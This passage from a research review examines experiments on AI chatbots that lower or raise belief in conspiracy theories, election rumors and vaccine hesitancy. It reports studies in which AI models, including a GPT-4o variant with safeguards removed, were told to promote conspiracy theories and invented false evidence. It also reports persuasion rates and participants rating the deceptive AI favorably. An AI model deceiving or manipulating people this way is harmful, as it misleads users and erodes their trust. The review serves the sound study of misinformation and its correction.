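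| Just-the-Facts | They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Concise | They told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | They left the participant's own evidence out of the statement to rate | 13.3 |
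| Belief-First Rating | They asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline, by about 7 points (interval 3 to 11). For each of the other versions, the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the baseline effect. This experiment had no control group. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in the second experiment's control group, the No Facts conversations lowered it by only 2 or 3 points.

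The No Facts AI still told people that their theory was false. It then turned to analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of conversations, its first message acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, while the other versions averaged about 13. (One such claim was that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out, which explains why it seems to wave without wind.)

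The other versions probably remained effective because they kept the evidence. The Concise AI wrote 52% fewer words than the baseline AI but made only 32% fewer factual claims, and much of what it cut was friendly talk. The Just-the-Facts AI also made much less effort to build rapport, and belief fell by about as much. Rapport therefore does not seem necessary, at least with paid study participants.

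The researchers also had language models rate how much the AI's first messages used different persuasion strategies. Belief fell about 5 points more for each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal, and about 3 points more for each additional standard deviation of references to sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made little or no difference. People whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic when asked afterward what had persuaded them. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the AI adapted its messages to each participant and people may not know what changed their minds.

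The effect was modestly larger among people who trusted AI more. Across three experiments, it was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point trust scale, but people with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by almost 11 points. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boissin and others in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a comparable amount.

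The No Facts instruction in *Just the Facts* removed specific facts, citations and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The researchers could also detect only large differences between versions, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still contribute a few points.

Their second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is necessary. One group received a single AI message responding to the reasons they had given, and could not reply. Belief fell by 11.8 points in this group, compared with 14.6 among people who had a full conversation. After subtracting the change in the control group, the researchers estimated that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

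The single message also had fewer dropouts, less than 1% compared with 5% for the conversation. Counting dropouts as unpersuaded slightly raises the single message's relative effect, to 82% of the conversation's. A corrector could therefore get most of the benefit by sending believers one message that addresses their reasons for believing the theory, though those reasons may be difficult to learn without a conversation.

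### Whether the evidence has to be true

These experiments show that evidence changes people's minds, but not that true evidence changes them more than false evidence. The No Facts version had almost no evidence, true or false, whereas a manipulator's AI can invent any amount of it. In one conversation, the AI cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the claim that some steel, presumably in the World Trade Center, had reached up to 1,000°C. If it had cited the same institute for a figure of 300°C, few participants would have noticed the error.

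Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that lies might make arguments more compelling, so models with fewer restrictions could be more persuasive than GPT-4. They called the difference between persuading people of true and false things a key open question.

Their data include a small accidental test of whether the AI also weakens true beliefs. About 1% of participants, or some two dozen people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MKUltra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. The AI had the same instructions to argue against it. Belief in these true conspiracies rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, though the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The effect differed significantly from the effect on other theories.

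This fits the idea that it is harder to talk people out of something true. But the result comes from only two dozen people, and GPT-4 Turbo may have confirmed to them that MKUltra happened, in which case the result is weak evidence about an AI that is willing to lie. The later experiments on AI that promotes conspiracy theories are a better test.

### Conspiracy theories about last week's news

Most of the theories in these studies are old, so a model can draw on decades of evidence against them. It has much less evidence to use in the days after a shocking event, when new conspiracy theories spread fastest.

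Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran two experiments under these conditions. The first began three days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the event. The second took place about a week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025 and included 1,042. Some participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory. Others read 15 fact-checked pieces of information about the event, and a control group debated cats and dogs with the AI.

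Compared with the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, roughly half the effect on older theories. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the list had very little effect. In the Trump experiment, the conversation did not increase people's trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had hardly offered one.

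Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives in the first case, so the AI relied less on facts and logic than it did against older theories. It relied more on the point that nobody knew enough yet to conclude there was a plot, asked more questions, and more often told people to look for reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the AI's strategies in that case were similar to those it used against older theories.

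The Trump result complicates the finding that facts account for most of the persuasive effect. Pointing out that a theory lacks good evidence is still a kind of reasoning, but it requires little knowledge. The believers also had little evidence, and the researchers suggest that their beliefs were not yet firmly held. However, a manipulator could use the same argument to cast doubt on a true account that officials have only just begun to document.

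An AI used to correct false beliefs can also be badly wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The main analysis included these conversations, and leaving them out did not substantially change the immediate effects.

More people quit when they had to argue with the AI. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the control conversation and none who read the list. The researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds. Under more pessimistic assumptions about who had left, debunking's advantage over the control conversation largely held in the Trump experiment, but its advantage over the list became uncertain. The main results of the Kirk experiment held under those assumptions too.

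The follow-ups tested whether the conversation had made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about other events, and the results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught an armed man hiding on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people.

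The Kirk experiment did not replicate this. About a month later, 872 believers answered questions about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, and the two groups' beliefs about it were practically the same. Those who had talked with the debunking AI scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. An analysis of individual changes suggested that 12% of a person's change in belief about Kirk carried over to the church shooting, but it did not compare randomly assigned groups, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

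### Antisemitic theories and election rumors

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested whether AI can weaken beliefs rooted in prejudice, which might be expected to resist evidence. Among 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, talking with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to a conversation about working from home.

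Another group had the conversation about working from home and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory. The message gave no counterarguments. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more. Because the message made the purpose of the study just as obvious, this difference helps rule out that people lowered their ratings only to please the researchers.

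After about a month, roughly half of the immediate effect remained by the researchers' main measure. The effect shrank largely because belief in the comparison group drifted down. Among people who had talked with the debunking AI, average belief fell from 82 to 67, then rose only to 70.

The effect on prejudice itself is much less certain. Participants as a whole did not come to view Jews more favorably. Views improved by about 7 points among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, but a direct comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference among these participants. *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), a press release from the Anti-Defamation League, which supported the study, reports a 25% improvement among them.

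Correctors can also warn people about false claims before they encounter them, an approach known as prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. The voters either talked with a chatbot or read an article written by the same model. For some, the material refuted rumors about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, while others got neutral material about related subjects. Everyone then read real published articles that spread the rumors.

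The warning lowered agreement with the rumors by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After reading the rumors, people without the warning believed them slightly more than at the start, and people with the warning believed them slightly less. About a week later, after the election, the difference was 2 points. The warning also raised confidence in the national vote at first, but the researchers could no longer detect this effect after the election, when voters' confidence shifted strongly depending on whether their side had won.

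These effects are much smaller than those on conspiracy theories, but in this experiment many participants had never believed the rumors, the chatbot followed a script, and participants read the false articles last. Articles that gave the warning worked about as well as the chatbot, but only about a tenth of participants read one, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Chatbots that promote vaccines

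An AI that corrects false beliefs about vaccination has a harder task, because the aim is for people to act. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or who weren't sure whether they had been. At the start, the parents rated their likelihood of having the child vaccinated within a year at an average of 27 out of 100.

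About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups. One group got nothing. Another read 600 to 700 words of health information from their own government. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. With one group it wrote in its usual style, and with the other it chatted in messages of no more than three sentences.

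All three approaches raised parents' intentions compared with doing nothing, by 0.53 standard deviations for the government leaflets, 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the chattier one. The intervals overlap a lot, so the leaflets may not have been better, but there is no sign that personal conversation added anything.

The chatbots' effects faded. After 15 days the chattier version still had a detectable effect and the usual one did not, a reversal that may just be noise. After 45 days only the leaflets had a detectable effect, and it had shrunk to 0.17. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who had received nothing, and American parents were no more likely to click a link to book one. The researchers recruited fewer parents than planned and only 893 answered the last survey, so a small lasting effect of the chatbots remains possible.

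About 19% of parents assigned to a chatbot also never gave a rating afterward, compared with 13% for the leaflets and 10% for no message. The researchers estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent. If parents left because the chatbot annoyed them, even the estimates of the immediate effects may be a little too high.

Two randomized trials found that a chatbot increased vaccination, or at least appointments for it. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls in Chinese middle schools. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes got a chatbot, and the rest got the usual local promotion of the vaccine. Two weeks later, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others.

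Most of that difference comes from appointments, which parents reported themselves. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine. Parents had to pay for it, and the version most of them wanted was in short supply, so some of the appointments may have been months away.

Unlike a chatbot that argues with a parent for three minutes, the system let parents lead the conversations with their own questions, typically 12, and use it whenever they liked for two weeks. It was based on GPT-4 but drew its answers from a database of information that public health experts had checked, including where to get the vaccine and how to book. The researchers also sent parents the link again every four days. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have produced part of the effect, since the other group received none.

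*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could get people aged 65 and over in Hong Kong to take a free vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which can cause pneumonia. Of the 187 people assigned to the chatbot, 29.4% had been vaccinated by the end of the study, compared with 18.7% of a control group of the same size. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent a picture of the receipt, which makes this the strongest evidence that a chatbot can change what people do.

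But this chatbot hardly argued with anyone. Once a month, for up to four months, it asked whether people intended to get vaccinated and then followed fixed rules. Those with no intention saw a video of a doctor explaining the risks of the disease. Those who were considering it saw a video about safety, with older people describing their mild side effects. Those who were ready got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals, and chose a time and place. Only 70 people asked the chatbot questions, which it answered by matching keywords to a database. The control group received a general video each month through a similar chatbot, so the difference came from the tailored program and not from using a chatbot.

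### Why conspiracy theories and vaccines give different results

Part of the contrast comes from the comparison groups. The large effects on conspiracy theories are relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. By that kind of standard, the HPV chatbots did reasonably well. Their immediate effects of 0.33 and 0.48 are close to the 0.37 and 0.38 for new conspiracy theories, although the researchers standardized these figures in slightly different ways. The HPV result looks disappointing mostly because Sehgal and colleagues also tested a good leaflet, which few of the conspiracy studies did.

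Static text has done well in some studies and badly in others. A single tailored message had most of the effect of a conversation against conspiracy theories, and articles worked about as well as a chatbot against election rumors. The list of facts about the shootings did poorly. This is probably because static text works when its author can guess what readers are worried about. In the antisemitism study, 60% of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement" theory came from just one participant each, too wide a variety to answer in one leaflet. Parents' worries about vaccines are more alike. In the Chinese trial, 89% of the chatbot's users asked about safety and side effects. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

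Conversation length is a less convincing explanation. The HPV conversations could be as short as three minutes, while the original debunking conversations took more than eight. Sehgal and colleagues mention another American trial in which a chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did, though those parents spent much more time with the chatbot. But *Just the Facts* found no loss from halving the AI's replies, and the median session with the Chinese chatbot lasted only 2.9 minutes. The successful vaccine trials all involved repeated contact over weeks or months.

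The outcome being measured probably matters most. A conspiracy believer only has to move a slider to rate a statement as less likely. A parent who has become convinced that the HPV vaccine is safe still has to find a clinic, perhaps pay, and bring a teenager along. Sehgal and colleagues point to a similar pattern in cancer screening, where a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy.

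A chatbot may not need to change people's attitudes to be useful. In the Chinese trial, the share of parents who were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the chatbot had no significant effect on it. More than 70% had been willing from the start. The chatbot seems to have helped some of them act on that willingness, which is a public health benefit but has little to do with winning an argument. In its group, 49% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the other group.

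Correctors face a disadvantage on vaccines that they don't face on the moon landing, because they need people to act. A health agency has to get parents to an appointment, whereas a manipulator who wants a child to go unvaccinated only needs the parents to put it off. Even if both sides' AIs moved beliefs by the same number of points, the manipulator's AI could therefore have more effect on how many children get the vaccine.

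## Experiments in which AI argues both for and against conspiracy theories

The debunking experiments don't show how well a manipulator's AI would have persuaded the same people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested persuasion in both directions. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI that argued either for ("bunking") or against ("debunking") a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The studies therefore measured both $E_m$ and $E_c$ from the earlier formula.

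### Why the studies used undecided people

Testing bunking on committed believers can't show how well it works, because someone who already rates a theory at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Testing debunking on committed skeptics has the same problem. People who start at 50 can move equally far in either direction, and they are probably also the people both sides most want to reach.

Participants had to pass two checks. They first described a conspiracy theory that they thought could be true or false, and gave their reasons for belief and doubt. A language model read the answers, and anyone who seemed firmly convinced either way got one more chance to describe a theory they were unsure about. Participants also needed a starting rating between 25 and 75, as described earlier. These ratings averaged 55 in the first study. The researchers then randomly assigned people to the bunking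 or debunking group, so the two groups had similar people, theories and starting beliefs.

In the first two studies, the researchers also allowed the AI to lie and invent evidence whichever side it argued. This makes the studies a good test of the truth advantage, since the same AI had the same freedom on both sides. But the debunking AI could lie too, so the studies don't quite compare a liar with an honest corrector. That probably matters little, since debunking worked about as well in a third study, where the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments.

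### Two studies with nearly equal effects

The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The table shows how many points average belief had moved from its starting level.

| | Study 1 (safeguards removed) | Study 2 (standard GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| After bunking | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After debunking | −12.1 | −12.9 |
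| Bunking's lead over debunking (95% interval) | 1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | −1.0 (−3.6 to 1.7) |
| After bunking and then a correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |

Neither study found a significant difference in size between the two effects, and the small differences they found pointed in opposite directions. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97% of bunking conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards.

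Combining the two studies also makes it less likely that a small advantage went undetected. An average that gives more weight to the more precise study puts bunking ahead by 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.5 points in favor of debunking to 2.2 points in favor of bunking. This rough calculation treats the two versions of GPT-4o as interchangeable, which seems reasonable because neither effect differed significantly between the studies. A 3-point advantage for debunking, about a quarter of the whole effect, would be hard to reconcile with these results.

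In Study 1 the two groups ended up 25.7 points further apart than they started, but without a control group we can't tell how much of that gap came from bunking raising belief and how much from debunking lowering it. Suppose undecided people would have dropped by 1.4 points anyway, as believers did in the control group of *Just the Facts*. Then bunking raised belief by 15.0 points and debunking lowered it by only 10.7, which gives the manipulator a lead of more than 4 points. An upward drift of the same size would instead give the corrector a lead of 1.3 points. Undecided people probably drift less than believers, because the researchers excluded both unusually high and unusually low first ratings, but these studies did not measure that drift.

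Theoretical arguments don't settle whether the best invented case for a false claim is more persuasive than the best case for the true one. For the conspiracy theories in these experiments, the two seem about equally persuasive in a single private conversation. This counts against the hope that people will notice bad arguments, at least when nobody else is there to point them out.

The bunking AI made false claims more often than the debunking AI. Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web access to check the claims relevant to each participant's theory, about 13 per conversation. It rated 26.5% of the bunking AI's claims as false in Study 1 and 22.8% in Study 2, compared with 11.8% and 4.5% for the debunking AI. A typical bunking conversation therefore contained about three false claims, but the bunking AI still persuaded participants.

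Bunking also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation did not discuss, just as debunking lowered it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

### Large shifts and small ones

The averages don't show that the two effects were spread differently across participants. In Study 1, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more in the AI's direction, compared with 7% in the bunking group, where small changes were more common. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that bunking persuaded many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded fewer people to more or less abandon theirs.

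Part of this difference could come from the scale. A person's rating can rise by 40 points only if it starts at 60 or below, and can fall by 40 only if it starts at 40 or above. The average starting rating was 55, and the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of participants started too high to rise by 40 points, while only about a tenth started too low to fall by 40.

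Among people with enough room on the scale, the shares become about 10% for bunking and 18% for debunking, so the scale probably explains only part of the gap. The researchers looked at the spread only after seeing the data, so it would be good to replicate this result with a prediction made in advance.

Whether large shifts matter more than small ones depends on how strongly people must believe a theory before they act on it. Someone who falls from 55 to 15 has mostly stopped believing the theory and will probably stop acting on it. Someone who rises from 55 to 65 is still unsure. If people act only on strong convictions, debunking has the advantage even though the averages are equal. If mild suspicion is enough, as it may be for a parent deciding whether to postpone a vaccination, many small increases could do more harm than a few large decreases do good.

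### Participants' opinions of the two AIs

Participants in Study 1 rated the bunking AI, which misled them, more favorably than the debunking AI. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI's, and gave it 6.15 out of 10 for the amount of new information it provided, compared with 5.14. They also found it more collaborative and less adversarial, but about equally biased. Study 2 had similar results.

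The paper is inconsistent about which AI participants preferred. The figures for Studies 1 and 2, the abstract and the discussion all indicate a preference for the bunking AI, but a sentence at the end of the results, which pools the ratings, indicates the opposite. The study-by-study figures are more detailed and agree with each other, which is some reason to trust them over the pooled result, but the preference for the bunking AI should be treated as provisional until the researchers resolve the discrepancy.

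If the preference is real, it has fairly ordinary explanations. Participants had named theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment while the bunking AI affirmed it, as Costello and colleagues point out. The bunking AI could also easily tell people something new by making it up, whereas most people have already heard the official account of the moon landing, for example.

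Trust in AI rose in both groups, which is surprising because the AI had just argued for a conspiracy theory with one of them. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 after bunking and 0.37 after debunking in Study 1. The difference between the groups was barely significant in Study 1 and not significant in Study 2. Its effect on later persuasion would also be tiny. In *Just the Facts*, each extra point of trust was associated with about 2 more points of belief change, so a 0.15-point advantage in trust would add about 0.3 points in the next conversation, even assuming that trust caused the change.

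The ratings could matter more for reach, because people choose which chatbots they talk to and may return more often to one they find informative and agreeable than to one that argues with them. That would help the manipulator, but these experiments can't detect it because their paid participants didn't have to decide whether to come back.

### A correction straight after the deception

The researchers did not leave people with the beliefs that the bunking AI had given them. After the second rating, the correction went as follows:

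1. A screen told participants that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and that the study was about AI persuasion.
2. Participants answered questions to confirm that they understood that some of the earlier statements were false.
3. They talked with another AI, which had the whole earlier conversation, including the bunking AI's instructions. Its task was to identify each false claim and correct it in detail.
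4. They rated the theory for a third time.

In Study 1, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after bunking and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. In one extreme case the paper describes, a Study 2 participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then dropped to 10 after the correction.

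These results estimate $E_b$, the effect of hearing both sides, for one order and one kind of correction. Subtracting the debunking effect from the bunking effect predicts that people in Study 1 would end up 1.5 points above their starting level of belief. Their belief ended up much lower than that, perhaps because they resented the deception or because the correction showed that the evidence they had relied on was fake.

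But people who had talked only with the debunking AI ended 12.1 points below their starting level in Study 1, and 12.9 below in Study 2. Those who heard the manipulator first ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. The correction reversed the damage without bringing people to where a corrector would have got them alone. (The correcting AI and the debunking AI had different instructions, so the gap of 6 to 10 points is only a rough estimate of what the manipulator's head start was worth.)

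These conditions were also about as favorable as a corrector could hope for, because the people who ran the deception admitted it and made sure everyone understood. Outside a study, a corrector usually has to persuade people that a source lied to them while the source denies it.

There is good evidence that such an admission helps. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), 292 Americans read invented news stories, such as one in which a researcher promoted a blood pressure drug for menopause symptoms. In different versions, a doctor said that the claim was false, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or did both. Each response reduced how much people relied on the claim when they later answered questions about the story. Correcting the claim worked better than discrediting the researcher,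 and doing both worked best.

A general warning about AI is a poor substitute for a detailed correction. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), participants read a one-sided article about trickle-down economics that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Some first read an explanation of why AI can be biased or wrong, which lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect. Correcting the article's content did reduce its influence, but only the explanation and correction together eliminated it. The correction in the bunking studies also combined a warning about the source with a detailed rebuttal.

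The correcting AI had other advantages besides the admission. It could address the exact false claims the person had heard, whereas a real corrector would often have to guess or ask. The bunking AI could not reply. The researchers had also just told participants that some of what they had heard was false, which made it fairly obvious which way their next rating should go. In Rabb and colleagues' study of antisemitic conspiracy theories, telling people that an AI considered their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory lowered that belief by about 4 points relative to the control group, without any counterarguments. Some of the 19-point fall may have come from a similar effect.

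The correction also came minutes after the deception, while a real one might come weeks later or never. Ecker and colleagues note that false claims tend to keep some influence however soon the correction comes, and may keep more when it comes late. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that reviews of many studies generally find that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. A correction that leaves belief lower than it was before the deception is therefore unusual, and the favorable conditions probably explain much of the difference.

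The third rating also came immediately after the correction, when its effect was presumably strongest. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) note in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* that corrections fade quickly from memory. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, people's ratings of false headlines fell after a correction and had partly recovered by a later test, but stayed lower than ratings of uncorrected headlines. Corrections through dialogue may last longer, since the debunking effect in the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues was still present after two months, although those participants had not just spent several minutes with an AI arguing for the conspiracy theory.

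The researchers did not test the correction in reverse, by telling people who had talked with the debunking AI that it had lied and having a second AI argue for the conspiracy theory. If belief had then risen far above its starting level, the correction's success would mostly reflect the advantage of speaking last and accusing the other side of lying, which manipulators can do too. If belief had barely recovered, the correction's truth would explain more of its success.

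### What people would post

The clearest advantage for correctors came from the fourth study, which had 1,272 participants and used several leading models. It measured participants' willingness to share mock social media posts they had written themselves. Debunking reduced willingness to share posts supporting their conspiracy theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised willingness to share posts against it by 22.2 points. Bunking had little effect on either.

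This result is surprising because the two sides had moved beliefs about equally in the earlier studies. Perhaps people post about a theory only once they feel fairly sure, and debunking makes more people fairly sure. Or supporting a conspiracy theory in public may be embarrassing, so people who have become more suspicious keep it to themselves. However, sharing of posts in favor of the theory could fall by 23.9 percentage points only if at least 23.9% of people would otherwise have shared one, so embarrassment can't have stopped everyone.

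The choice of models may also have contributed. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, so any average that includes its conversations will understate what a manipulator could do with a model that complies.

Costello and colleagues plausibly infer that correctors may win where both sides compete. If both AIs change the minds of the people they talk with by the same amount, but only the corrector's audience goes on to post about it, the corrector also influences people it never talked with. If both AIs talk with the same number of people, even a small effect from those posts would give the corrector more influence overall.

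When the manipulator reaches more people than the corrector, each post has to change belief much more to make up the difference. In the town from the earlier example, the manipulator talks with 1,000 people and the corrector with 100, and each conversation moves belief by 12 points. The manipulator adds 12,000 points of belief and the corrector removes 1,200, leaving a gap of 10,800. If the sharing results carried over exactly, the corrector's 100 conversations would lead to about 24 fewer posts for the rumor and 22 more against it. To close the gap, each of these 46 changes would have to reduce total belief by about 235 points, for example by one point in each of 235 readers.

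An ordinary person's post seems unlikely to achieve that. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, a list of 15 fact-checked pieces of information lowered belief by only about 1 point compared with the control group, even though participants were paid to read it. A post that goes viral could do far more, but so could a viral post supporting the rumor.

Many readers of a post against a conspiracy theory will be hearing about the theory for the first time. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections shown to people who had not already seen the false claim. The corrections did not backfire, but after a week they no longer reduced people's reliance on the claim.

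A more basic problem with the inference is that the study compared people who had talked with one side to people who had talked with the other, so it didn't measure what someone would post after hearing both. Manipulators who can't get people to post for them can also write the posts themselves. And what people write in a survey, where no friends or strangers will see it, may differ from what they would post under their own name.

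The sharing result is probably the paper's best evidence in favor of correctors, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. Correctors gain an extra advantage from each conversation, which could decide the outcome if the two sides have similar reach.

### Committed believers and lasting effects

Using undecided people made the comparison fair, but the results don't show whether an AI could talk a convinced skeptic into a theory as easily as it talks a believer out of one. In an exploratory analysis of the first three studies, debunking was less effective relative to bunking among people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general. The balance could therefore be worse for correctors among the people they most need to reach. All the participants were American, which also limits who the results apply to.

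More importantly, nobody knows how long the belief created by bunking lasts. Everyone in the bunking group received a correction within minutes, so nobody could measure their uncorrected belief later. Debunking's effect on believers lasted at least two months. If a manipulator and a corrector each moved people by 12 points, and the manipulator's effect halved in a month, it would be down to 6 points while the corrector's was still 12. If both effects lasted equally long, they would still be equal.

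A person who has just come to suspect that the moon landing was faked will keep running into people and articles that treat the landing as real, which could wear the suspicion down. But they might also look for material that supports it. Researchers can't easily test which happens, because they would have to leave people misled for weeks. They could perhaps use invented events that affect no one, like the news stories that Ecker and colleagues used, but people may not hold on to a belief about a made-up restaurant closure the way they would to one about their own government.

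## Experiments on whether accurate arguments persuade better

In the conspiracy experiments, the same AI moved undecided people about as far toward a theory as away from it. This is evidence against the idea that accurate arguments persuade better, but conspiracy theories are an unusual test. Few people can check what governments did in secret, and a small share of the theories may be true. Quiz questions are a cleaner test because they have known answers that people can often remember or work out.

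### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted in real time with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the persuader would argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help them.

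Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Right answers therefore had an advantage of 43 percentage points with Claude and 50 with humans, but most of this has nothing to do with persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. A persuader who typed nothing would therefore succeed about 70% of the time when assigned the right answer and 30% of the time when assigned the wrong one, a gap of 40 percentage points.

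We can measure the persuaders' effect by comparing quiz takers' accuracy with that of people who worked alone. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up study that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and replaced some of the original questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Correct answers alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
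|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

On this measure, truthful persuasion no longer has an advantage. Human persuaders lowered accuracy by lying as much as they raised it by telling the truth, and both AI models lowered it somewhat more than they raised it. But an accuracy of 70% can rise by only 30 percentage points and can fall by 70, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited the gains from truthful persuasion.

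One way to adjust for this is to divide each change by the largest change possible, which restores the truth advantage. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). The corresponding figures are 26% and 11% for humans, and 34% and 23% for DeepSeek.

Which measure is better depends on the question. The raw change shows how much better or worse informed a group ends up, which is what matters to a society in which most people start out right. The adjusted change comes closer to measuring whether mistaken people are easier to persuade than people who are right. It can't fully settle this, because people who would have answered wrongly may have been guessing, and guesses are easy to change.

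The figures are also slightly inconsistent. With only two answers to choose from, people who follow correct advice 88.6% of the time should get 88.6% of those questions right, but the reported accuracy is 82.4%. Given that discrepancy, the difference between Claude's 12.2 and 15.1 is too small to mean much.

Another hopeful result for correctors was that people followed Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but followed its right advice about as often as before. People who stuck confidently with a right answer while Claude argued against it were also less likely to follow Claude afterward (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). Perhaps they noticed the model was wrong and trusted it less. They may also be harder to persuade in general, though the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference.

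### How confidence changes the result

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) accounted for what participants already knew by first having them answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rate their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one.

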